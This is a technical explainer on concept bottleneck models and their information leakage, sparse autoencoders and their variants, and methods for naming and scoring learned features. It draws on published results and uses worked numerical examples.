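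Joint training rewards such a code directly, because the code lowers the outcome loss and barely raises the concept loss. Sequential training doesn't prevent it, even though the concept predictor finishes training before it can learn anything from the outcome. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a bottleneck to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither the training data nor the test data contained any 4s or 5s, so the right answer to both concepts was always "no". The head should therefore have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

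This is possible because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the score for "is a 4" contains some information about which other digit the image shows.

The concepts don't even have to mean anything. In another test with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by a random boundary through the space of images. They then compared a head that received the yes-or-no labels with one that received the predicted scores:

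| Random concepts | Accuracy from labels | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given all the pixels reached 99% accuracy. The scores for 100 meaningless concepts carried most of the information that network used. A bottleneck's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its named concepts explain the outcome.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) links leakage to the assumption that the concepts are sufficient to predict the outcome. Leakage is more useful for prediction when the list of concepts is incomplete, but a complete list doesn't prevent it. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained model all three concepts that determined the outcome, each concept's score still contained some information about the other two, although the concepts were independent in the data.

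Havasi and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy on the bird photographs. Their "soft" bottlenecks pass on a score for each concept, while their "hard" ones pass on only yes or no. The middle column counts a photograph as correct only if the model gets all 112 concepts right.

| Bottleneck | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, *λ* = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
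| Soft, joint, *λ* = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, *λ* = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model in the fourth row identified 82% of the birds but got every trait right in only one photograph in a thousand. Koh and colleagues used the same *λ* for their joint bird model and reported that it got only 3.1% of individual traits wrong. These figures are compatible, because 3.1% of 112 traits is three or four mistakes per photograph. Average concept accuracy, the usual check, can therefore be high for a model that gets something wrong in almost every photograph.

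Leakage also undermines interventions, because setting "fur" to exactly 1 erases whatever information the decimals encoded. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, the sequential and joint soft models still made mistakes after receiving the true value of every concept.

### Random words as concepts

Long concept lists written by language models leave a lot of room for leakage. Yan and colleagues tested this by replacing each of GPT-3's phrases with one to five random English words. CLIP scored each bird photograph against these random strings, and a linear head predicted the species from the scores. With 512 strings, the number of dimensions in the CLIP activation, accuracy matched that of GPT-3's phrases. Accuracy was a little lower with 256 strings and dropped sharply with 64.

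Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". These did worse than random words when there were many of them and better when there were few. This fits their proposed explanation that random words have nearly perpendicular embeddings, so a large number of them preserves almost everything in the activation. The wing phrases have similar embeddings and preserve less, but each one describes a feature of a bird.

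A small example shows how meaningless scores can preserve everything. Take a two-number activation and a linear probe that computes 2*a*₁ − *a*₂. Now replace the activation with two arbitrary "concept" scores:

*s*₁ = *a*₁ + *a*₂

*s*₂ = *a*₁ + 2*a*₂

A head that computes 5*s*₁ − 3*s*₂ outputs exactly 2*a*₁ − *a*₂, the same as the probe, whatever names someone gives to *s*₁ and *s*₂.

Srivastava and colleagues prove the general case. For *k* random directions in a space of *r* dimensions, the best linear head approximates a linear probe with weights *w* to within an expected squared error of

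error ≤ *v*(1 − *k*/*r*)|*w*|² for *k* < *r*

error = 0 for *k* ≥ *r*

where *v* is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls steadily as the list grows, and once there are as many concepts as dimensions, the bottleneck no longer restricts a linear head at all. The theorem covers linear concept layers with random weights, which is close to what happens when CLIP scores images against random words.

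### Limiting what the head can use

The obvious remedy for leakage is to pass only yes-or-no concept labels to the head. A hard bottleneck can sample these labels from the predicted probabilities, run the head on each set and average the results. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested hard labels on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the outcome. A soft bottleneck still scored well, while the hard one fell to around 50%, as it should. Averaging soft scores over several randomised runs of the predictor did not remove the leakage.

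Hard answers can reduce accuracy when the predictor treats concepts separately. For example, it might predict both "fur" and "scales", which never occur together. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts in sequence, using the earlier answers to predict each new one. With this method, accuracy is within a point of the best soft model (last row of their table). However, the trait labels are the same for every member of a species, so the predictor might partly work by recognising the species and then filling in its traits, and the results in the table can't rule this out.

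Hard yes-or-no answers can also leak information. In the test with random boundaries, 100 meaningless answers were enough for 78.3% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%. Each answer shows which side of a boundary an image lies on, and together the answers locate the image fairly well.

A second kind of remedy limits how many concepts a decision may use. Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is simple to compute for a linear head:

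NEC = (non-zero weights in the head) / (number of classes)

Training with a stronger penalty on the weights sets more of them to zero. By adjusting the penalty, the user can compare bottlenecks at the same NEC, often 5, so that a longer list of concepts gives no automatic advantage.

De Santis and colleagues point out a drawback. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. This may be too few if a class is varied, as with pineapples, which may be peeled or still growing in a field. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead counts the concepts that matter for each image. The contribution of concept *k* to a class is

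*u*ₖ = |score of *k* × weight of *k* for that class|

For each image and class, NCC counts the fewest concepts whose contributions add up to at least a share *τ* of the total, then averages these counts. For example, if four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 10, and *τ* = 0.95 requires a sum of at least 9.5. The largest two contributions add up to 9 and the largest three to 9.6, so the count is 3.

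Schrodi and colleagues found that the label-free CBM used essentially all of its 212 concepts for each bird, and 4,238 out of 4,521 for each ImageNet photograph. Its head has few non-zero weights for any one class, but the model compares all the classes to choose one, so nearly every concept contributes. When De Santis and colleagues limited it to an NCC of 5, its accuracy on the birds was 58.1%, compared with 74.4% in the unrestricted test. An explanation that lists only its top five concepts would therefore leave out much of what produced the higher accuracy.

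A low count doesn't guarantee that the concepts match their names, though. The detector in VLG-CBM searches for a phrase only in images of the classes that the phrase was written for, so the phrase never gets a positive label in other classes. Learning such a concept is almost the same as learning the class. De Santis and colleagues replaced the phrases with random words and still got close to the original network's accuracy on the birds, with an NCC of only about 1.5. When they searched for every concept in every image, accuracy fell with both real phrases and random words, though the real phrases did slightly better at low counts. With real phrases and an NCC of 5, accuracy was 69.1%.

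This problem is in the labels rather than the head, so limiting the number of concepts can't fix it. De Santis and colleagues found that random words did much better than chance even without this problem. They say that NCC controls leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

### Letting unnamed information through on purpose

If information will get past the concepts anyway, a designer can give it a separate route. The simplest is a side channel, a direct connection from the input to the outcome head:

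*ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*, *z*(*x*))

Here *z* is a set of extra units with no names. Similarly, the post-hoc CBM can add a correction, computed from the activation, to the prediction made from concepts. Accuracy improves, but Koh and colleagues warn that interventions become harder to interpret. If the user changes "black wings" to "no", the side channel may still carry the information that the wings are black. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also notes that the extra information is hard to interpret and to separate from the named concepts.

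Havasi and colleagues designed a side channel that the user can switch off. It consists of yes-or-no units, 20 for a hospital dataset and 100 for the birds. A small additional network estimates those units from the named concepts alone. Using this estimate in place of the real side channel removes whatever only the input could supply. The difference between the two gives a completeness score:

*C* = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*)

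*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *C* is 1 if the input adds no information beyond the concepts, and 0 if the concepts are useless. When Havasi and colleagues withheld some of the concepts, the side channel recovered the lost accuracy and corrections still worked, although on the birds, corrections were less effective when the user corrected only one or two groups of traits. The user can then tell from a low *C* that the list is incomplete, but not what is missing.

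Concept embeddings mix the two routes. In the concept embedding model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2022, each concept has a vector instead of a single score. The model computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent" from the input, then mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability *p*:

embedding = *p* × (present vector) + (1 − *p*) × (absent vector)

A person can still intervene by setting *p* to 0 or 1. But both vectors depend on the photograph and can encode much more than the named concept. With *p* set to 1, the head still receives the whole "present" vector, including anything it encodes about the bill or the background, so the label "black wings" describes only part of what the head uses.

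Whether leakage is acceptable depends on the purpose. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that not all leakage has to be removed. Havasi and colleagues likewise recommend using the side channel where accuracy matters most and a partial explanation is enough. That seems reasonable for sorting holiday photographs, but less so when a user wants to find out which concept was missing.

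Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether a spare unit could reveal the missing concept. They generated data from three independent numbers, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. The concepts were the signs of the three numbers, but the model had labels for only two. Those two signs determine the answer when they agree, but the answer depends on the third when they differ, so a head given only the two true signs can be right at most 75% of the time.

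The experiment measures AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A network given the two true signs reached 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with just those two concepts reached 0.999, so information about the third sign must have passed through the scores. Each of the two scores also predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75, although neither score was named for that sign.

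They then added a third, unlabelled unit, hoping that it would learn the missing concept. Across repeated runs, its AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4, and in some runs it encoded the two named concepts instead. Nothing in training pushed the missing concept into the third unit as long as the head could get it from anywhere in the bottleneck. The leaked information improved the predictions, but users could not identify it from the concept names or the third unit.

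## Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder consists entirely of unlabelled units like the spare one that Mahinpei and colleagues added. It often has many thousands, but its training limits how many can be active at once. If photographs are combinations of a few recurring properties, the autoencoder should be able to rebuild their activations with the fewest active units by devoting one unit to each property.

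### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE has two layers. The encoder computes a number for each unit, which we will call its code. The decoder multiplies each unit's atom by its code and adds up the results:

*z*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *a* + *b*ᵢ)

*â* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*₀

Here *e*ᵢ is the direction that unit *i* measures, and *d*ᵢ is its atom, a row of the dictionary *D*. The second line has the same additive form as the linear representation hypothesis, plus a constant *b*₀. In the original version, training minimises

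loss = |*a* − *â*|² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which favours solutions where most codes are zero. A larger *λ* turns off more units but makes the reconstruction worse.

Halving every code and doubling the length of every atom halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) closes this loophole by fixing the length of every atom at 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each code in the penalty by the length of its atom.

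The expansion factor is the number of units divided by the length of the activation, *m*/*r*. It ranges from 2 to over 100, according to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026). L0 is the average number of non-zero codes per input. For example, an SAE with an expansion factor of 16 has 8,192 units if the activation has length 512. If its L0 is 32, about 32 of those units have non-zero codes for a typical input.

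### Three atoms in a plane

A small example shows when this works. Take a plane with three atoms of length 1, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

*d*₁ = (1, 0)

*d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)

*d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder. The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also share directions between encoder and decoder. There are no biases here, so each code is the dot product of the activation with an atom, or zero if that product is negative.

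| Concepts present | Activation | Codes | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*d*₁ | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2*d*₁ + *d*₂ | (1.5, 0.866) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The SAE recovers a single concept exactly, but when two are present, it misses the second. Any two of these atoms have a dot product of −0.5, so the second unit receives 1 from its own concept and −1 from the first, which cancel. The first unit's activation is also too low, at 1.5 instead of 2.

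A slower algorithm that tried every pair of atoms would still find the right one from the activation in the second row, because no other pair adds up to (1.5, 0.866) in positive amounts. Different encoder weights wouldn't be enough, because the first unit would need one weighted sum when *d*₂ is present and another when *d*₃ is to read the first concept correctly in every mixture of two.

The third row is worse, because an activation with all three concepts in equal amounts is identical to one with none, so no algorithm could tell them apart. Recovery therefore needs few concepts to be active at once, both because interference can hide a concept from the encoder and because, when too many are active, different sets of concepts may produce the same activation.

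Nearly perpendicular atoms in a larger space interfere less with each other, but the interference adds up when many concepts are present. Bricken and colleagues note that finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They chose the simple encoder partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network can't access. That reason is sensible for explaining the network, but less so for finding all the information the activation contains about a bird.

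### From 512 atoms to 34 million

In 1996, Olshausen and Field proposed learning sparse dictionaries from data, and the approach became influential in image processing. The current wave of research began when people applied it to language model activations.

Cunningham and colleagues worked with two small models from the Pythia family, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 numbers, and tried dictionaries from half to eight times that length. Each training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The resulting features scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than neurons, random directions or the components found by standard statistical methods. The advantage was largest in the early layers and had almost disappeared by the last.

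A month later, Bricken and colleagues published results for a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 atoms in detail. More training data made the features subjectively sharper.

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms. Fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One unit responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also responded to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

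Soon afterwards, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million atoms on GPT-4. They also reported how well GPT-4 worked when they replaced its activations with the reconstructions. The usual measure is the recovered loss:

recovered loss = (*L*₀ − *L*ᵣ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

*L* is the language model's normal prediction loss, *L*ᵣ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and *L*₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 100% means the reconstruction does not increase the loss.

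The 16-million-atom SAE scored 98.2%, but this score compares its reconstructions with erasing the activation, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good. Gao and colleagues therefore calculated that training a language model to the loss GPT-4 had with the reconstructions would take 10% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4. They also say that many of their features, especially those from GPT-4, still respond to more than one thing.

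### Shrunken codes

The L1 penalty depends on how large the codes are as well as how many are on. In the first row of the example, the best code for the first unit minimises (2 − *z*)² + *λz*, which gives

*z* = 2 − *λ*/2

With *λ* = 0.4, the code is 1.8 even though the true amount is 2. Researchers call this shrinkage.

The TopK version, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Makhzani and Frey, drops the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest codes for each input, sets the rest to zero and minimises only the reconstruction error. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues froze the atoms and the choice of active units, then refitted the codes. Refitting raised the codes of L1-trained SAEs on average, but not those of TopK SAEs. It closed only part of the gap in reconstruction quality, so shrinkage wasn't the only problem with L1.

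Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe a related problem with ReLU. Suppose a unit reads 2 when its concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent, because of interference. ReLU keeps the false 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from every reading removes it but lowers the true reading to 1.7. Their JumpReLU function gives each unit a threshold *θ*:

JumpReLU(*u*) = *u* if *u* > *θ*, otherwise 0

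With a threshold of 0.5, the unit correctly outputs 2 and 0. Training directly penalises the number of active units. A small change in the threshold usually changes nothing for a given input, so the ordinary gradient with respect to the threshold is zero. The method instead estimates a useful gradient from readings close to the threshold.

On the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same L0. Human and automated raters found randomly chosen features about equally interpretable under both methods. Both methods produced some features that were active on over 10% of tokens. Such features tend to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 features.

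### Dead units

A unit that is off for every input receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it tends to stay off. Templeton and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it stayed off over 10 million tokens. By that standard, 2% of the units in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million units working.

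Bricken and colleagues revived dead units by periodically resetting their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a small extra loss that trained dead units to reconstruct what the live units missed. Only 7% of the units in their 16-million-unit SAE were dead with these measures, compared with up to 90% without such measures.

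### A fixed number of active units

TopK uses the same number of units for a gull against an empty sky as for a gull in a crowded harbour. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the limit to a whole batch instead. BatchTopK keeps the *n* × *k* largest codes across a batch of *n* inputs. Their SAE used a single unit on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The lowest counts came from the marker at the start of a text, which contains little information. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so the codes for one photograph don't depend on which others the user processes with it.

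Like BatchTopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary between inputs, but users can reach a chosen average (L0) only by trying different penalties. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B at every sparsity level tested. Yet JumpReLU did less damage to the model's predictions at all but the sparsest level, so a smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has kept what the network uses. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the features.

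In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (May 2026) argue that the variation in how many units BatchTopK activates per input is largely incidental, since several high codes may be redundant. They train a small network to predict how many units each input needs, with a penalty if the average exceeds a budget. During training, each unit gets a weight between 0 and 1 instead of being on or off, so that gradients can pass through. But this meant the SAE could encode information in units with tiny weights, a problem much like leakage in concept bottlenecks. The last phase of training therefore switches to a strict on-or-off choice.

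### Features that split or absorb one another

Other faults concern what the features represent. In feature splitting, several narrow units divide up a concept that a smaller dictionary might cover with one. In an early example from Cunningham and colleagues, one unit responded to apostrophes before "s", another to those in words like "we'll" and a third to those in words like "don't". Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A birdwatcher might want separate units for two kinds of wing bar, but someone looking for a single "wing bar" unit would find only units that each cover part of the concept.

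Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose "black wings" and "crow" have perpendicular directions *p* and *c*, each of length 1, and every photograph of a crow contains *p* + *c*. Two units, one for each direction, would each have a code of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2*λ*. A single unit with a length-1 direction along *p* + *c* gives the same reconstruction with a code of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. It also uses one active unit instead of two, so TopK training creates a similar incentive. The "black wings" unit then stays off for crows, so it misses some of the most obvious examples of black wings.

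*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) calls this hard absorption. In the soft form, the general unit stays on, but its code falls as the specific unit's code rises. Checking only whether a unit is on or off would miss the soft form.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are meant to prevent this. In the version that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed in 2025, training optimises several nested dictionaries at once. For example, the first 1,000 atoms have to rebuild the activation by themselves, and so do the first 4,000 and the full set. If the "crow" atom comes late in the list, the early atoms must represent a crow's black wings without it.

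This has only limited benefit. Grandien and colleagues compared SAEs with hierarchical structure on visual data and found that both forms of absorption still damaged the hierarchies. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports hardly any difference between Matryoshka and ordinary BatchTopK on a different measure. At the same dictionary size and target L0, probes that read a single unit were right 77.2% of the time with Matryoshka and 76.7% with BatchTopK. Absorption may have no complete cure as long as training rewards sparsity, because it is often the sparser solution.

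### Images, molecules and time

The algorithm is not specific to language. On an image encoder, an SAE can train on the activations of image patches instead of tokens, or on one embedding per image. Lanza and colleagues study an SAE on LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. The SAE has 131,072 units, with 256 active at a time, and the same units respond to image patches and to words. Stępień and colleagues list applications to image generators and radiology report writing, and Peng and colleagues point to work on biological models.

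The fraction of units active at once varies widely between SAEs. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies a BatchTopK SAE to 256-dimensional activations from a network that designs molecules. On average, 64 of the SAE's 1,024 units are active, or 1 in 16. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also uses 64 active units, but its SAE for GPT-4o has 2.1 million units, so only about 1 in 33,000 is active.

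Some recent work questions whether an SAE should treat every token separately. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that BatchTopK training amounts to assuming that the codes of different samples are independent. That assumption is wrong for a property such as "this passage is in French", which usually lasts for many tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends BatchTopK by learning a timescale for each feature. Neighbouring patches of a photograph aren't independent either, since a black wing usually covers several.

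### What takes the place of labels

An SAE needs no labels, but its user still makes choices that affect which concepts it can find.

The user first has to choose how much sparsity to impose. Peng and colleagues give the usual justification for sparsity, which is that a dataset may span a huge number of concepts but a single sentence or image contains very few. This doesn't establish whether "few" means 30 or 300. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a natural value by varying the sparsity penalty, but reconstruction error and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no obvious place to stop.

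An SAE's decoder is linear, so the SAE has to approximate a circular concept, such as the days of the week, with several atoms. Each atom might look like a separate concept, although they are all parts of a single cycle.

The size of an SAE's dictionary affects how finely it separates concepts. With too few atoms, rare concepts must share atoms or go missing. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active unit, by having an atom for each possible activation. Its loss would be excellent, but it would reveal no structure in the activations. Users therefore can't choose the right size from the loss alone, and SAEs of different sizes may give different lists of features (a later section considers whether any of them is correct).

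The atoms in a dictionary also depend on its training data. A dictionary trained on garden birds is unlikely to include an atom for webbed feet. The SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* learned from documents like those in GPT-4o's original training data, and the researchers then applied it to chat conversations with later versions of the model. This can work well, as the pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge suggest, but a property that appears only in the new setting may have no atom of its own. The atoms also depend on the layer and on whether the SAE is trained on patches or whole images. If the activations come from CLIP, human language has already influenced them, because CLIP learned from captions.

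### A loss without an outcome

The loss does not include the bird's species, so one dictionary can be used for any number of later questions, and training does not reward hiding information about the species in the codes. But most features may be irrelevant to any particular outcome. A dictionary for bird photographs will probably include atoms for branches, water, blurred backgrounds and camera angles, because these vary between photographs.

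The loss can also neglect a concept that matters. In an invented example, sand in the background adds 3 along its direction in half of the photographs, while a pale ring around the eye adds 0.5 along another in 2% of them. If the directions are perpendicular to each other and to everything else, omitting an atom raises the average squared error by:

sand: 0.5 × 3² = 4.5

eye ring: 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005

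Leaving out the sand adds 900 times as much reconstruction error as leaving out the ring. An L1 penalty also shrinks the ring's best code to 0.5 − *λ*/2, so its unit never turns on when *λ* is 1 or more. Yet the ring might be the only thing that distinguishes two species. A black-box probe trained on those species could learn to use it, even though the SAE might have no atom for it.

Even when the right atom exists, it is one of thousands of unnamed directions. To find it, the user must either apply the outcome labels after training or inspect the features and work out what each one responds to.

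## Turning a direction into a named concept

Naming an SAE's units is a separate step after training. Unlike the training, it relies on human labels, though often indirectly, through another model that learned from them.

In Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017 for naming neurons, the labels were still in plain view. The method used Broden, a dataset in which annotators had labelled images pixel by pixel. It takes the image regions where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the regions labelled for each concept:

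overlap = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04. The method can't return a concept that nobody labelled, and as Oikarinen and Weng (2022) point out in *CLIP-Dissect*, adding a concept means labelling more pixels.

### Choosing a word from a list

CLIP-Dissect replaces the pixel labels with CLIP's judgement. The user supplies unlabelled photographs and a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English. The procedure has three steps:

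1. CLIP scores how well each word fits each photograph.
2. The network under study processes the same photographs, and the user records how active the unit is on each.
3. The unit gets the word whose scores best match its activity.

The best match depends on how one compares the two sets of numbers. Oikarinen and Weng got their best results from a refined version of

score of word *t* = ln *p*(*t* given the unit's top photographs) − *λ* ln *p*(*t*)

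where *p*(*t*) is how well the word fits the units in that layer on average. A word like "bird" that suits many units therefore loses points. They tested this on a classifier's output neurons, whose correct names are the class names. It chose the right one of 1,000 names for 77% of the neurons on average, compared with 10% for plain cosine similarity. Neurons in general are harder to name, and in a separate check of 500 random ones, the descriptions were a good match for 65.5%.

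CLIP-Dissect also correctly named 22 of 59 output neurons for bird species using photographs that included no birds. For example, it named a heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The name must have come from what CLIP had learned about herons from captions written by people.

If the SAE was trained on CLIP's own embeddings, the user doesn't need photographs for naming. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, compare each atom directly with the text embeddings of 20,000 words:

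name of unit *i* = the word *t* with the largest cos(*d*ᵢ, *T*(*t*))

Here *T*(*t*) is CLIP's embedding of the word. Because CLIP puts text and images in the same space, an atom for striped things may lie close to the embedding of "striped". DINOv2 has no text embeddings to compare an SAE's atoms with.

Rao and colleagues asked people whether the images that most activated a unit had something in common, and if so, whether the unit's name described it. The units did better on both questions than CLIP's own neurons. But some units with a clear common theme still had the wrong name, possibly because the list contained only single words and so had no name for a concept like "solid wing pattern".

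### Having a model write the name

A language model can name a feature by writing a phrase instead of choosing a word. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) showed 40 short passages per feature to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating words marked and their activation strengths listed. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features. For vision models, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that their labels were chosen as the best explanation more than twice as often as those of the strongest competing method.

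The choice of examples affects the name. When Paulo and colleagues showed only the strongest activations, the names were often concise but did not cover the rest of the activation range. Sampling evenly from each tenth of the range sometimes made the names too broad to be useful.

Examples that don't activate a feature help to narrow its name. De Santis and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ten images that activated a feature and ten that did not, and chose half of the non-activating images for their similarity to the activating ones. If the activating images all show birds with black wings, randomly chosen non-activating images might leave "black bird" possible, while a non-activating image of a black-backed bird with pale wings would rule it out. They also told GPT-4.1 not to use class names, since a feature called "crow" would explain little about how the model recognises crows.

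A model can also describe an activation directly in free text. Paulo and colleagues mention a technique by Kharlapenko and colleagues in which the user asks a language model what a placeholder word means and inserts the feature into the model's activations at that word. The model's answer serves as the description.

Another approach is to train a model to write the descriptions. MILAN, an early example from 2022, still worked from images: people captioned sets of images that activated a neuron, and a model learned to produce similar captions. Oikarinen and Weng, who were comparing MILAN with their own method, found its descriptions sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong. A model trained to write descriptions will usually write a fluent one even if the direction represents nothing, so the user can't tell from the description alone whether the model made it up.

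### Testing the name

The usual test gives the name to a second model, which labels new inputs according to whether the name applies. The user then compares these labels with the feature's activity. In detection scoring, the model labels whole passages or images. In fuzzing, it receives a passage with some words highlighted and classifies whether those words fit the name. In simulation, an older test, the model predicts the feature's strength at every word, and the user correlates the predictions with the true values.

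The result of a detection test has two parts:

precision = (marked inputs where the feature is active) / (all marked inputs)

recall = (marked inputs where the feature is active) / (all inputs where the feature is active)

In the invented example below, a feature responds to any dark plumage, and most strongly to black wings. A naming model given only the strongest activations labeled it "black wings".

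| Feature's activity | Photographs | Marked "black wings" | Marked "dark plumage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Moderate | 30 | 12 | 27 |
| Weak | 50 | 5 | 38 |
| None | 900 | 4 | 15 |

"Black wings" has a precision of 90% (36/40) but a recall of only 36% (36/100), while "dark plumage" has 85% for both. Testing only the 20 photographs with the strongest activations would hardly separate the two names, since "black wings" applies to 19 of them and "dark plumage" to all 20. Overall accuracy isn't much better as a guide, because "black wings" gets 93% and a name that applied to no photographs would get 90%.

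Many tests use equal numbers of active and inactive inputs, which makes precision look better than it would be in use. Suppose a feature's name applies to 85% of the photographs that activate the feature and 5% of those that don't. With 100 photographs of each kind, the name's precision is 85/90, or 94%. If only 100 photographs out of 10,000 activate the feature, the name also applies to 495 that don't, and its precision falls to 15%.

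### How well names score

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, by Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), compares naming strategies on computer-generated faces, tissue slides from cancer patients and satellite images. GPT-4.1 named each feature, then used the name to classify new images. The table gives average F1 scores in percent, where guessing would score about 50. The first three rows vary how strongly an image must activate the feature to count as a positive example. The last two vary the negative examples.

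| Examples shown | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives above the 10th percentile | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Positives above the 50th percentile | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Positives above the 90th percentile | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Random real negatives | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Generated negatives | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Strong activations work best for faces but not for the other two. Meissen and colleagues suggest that the strongest activations in real data are often outliers. For example, a feature for pale staining in tissue may respond most strongly to empty slides.

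The generated negatives come from an image generator meant to remove only the concept in question. This is easy to imagine for glasses on a face but not for open water in a satellite image, where hardly anything else would remain. Even for faces, generated negatives did worse than random ones when a smaller model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the names. So a strategy that works for one dataset or naming model may not suit another.

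Meissen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 name probe directions for 14 known facial attributes. The automatic names scored 85.2% on average, close to the 88.2% for the true names, even though some were inaccurate. GPT-4.1 named the "red lipstick" direction "dark/black lipstick" and the "dark hair" direction "visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

A wrong name can score well if it describes something that usually accompanies the true concept. Let *φ* be the F1 score that the true name would get, and let *c* be the share of cases of each concept that also show the other. If the errors are independent, Meissen and colleagues show that the wrong name's score is about

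F1 = *c* × *φ*

If *c* is 0.8, a feature that detects black wings perfectly but that a model mislabels "black back" would score 0.8. A correctly named feature that tracks its concept less well could get the same score. Photographs of birds with black backs and pale wings would distinguish the two cases, but a random test set may contain few of them.

Scores for language models are similar. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and finds that more specific features tend to score higher.

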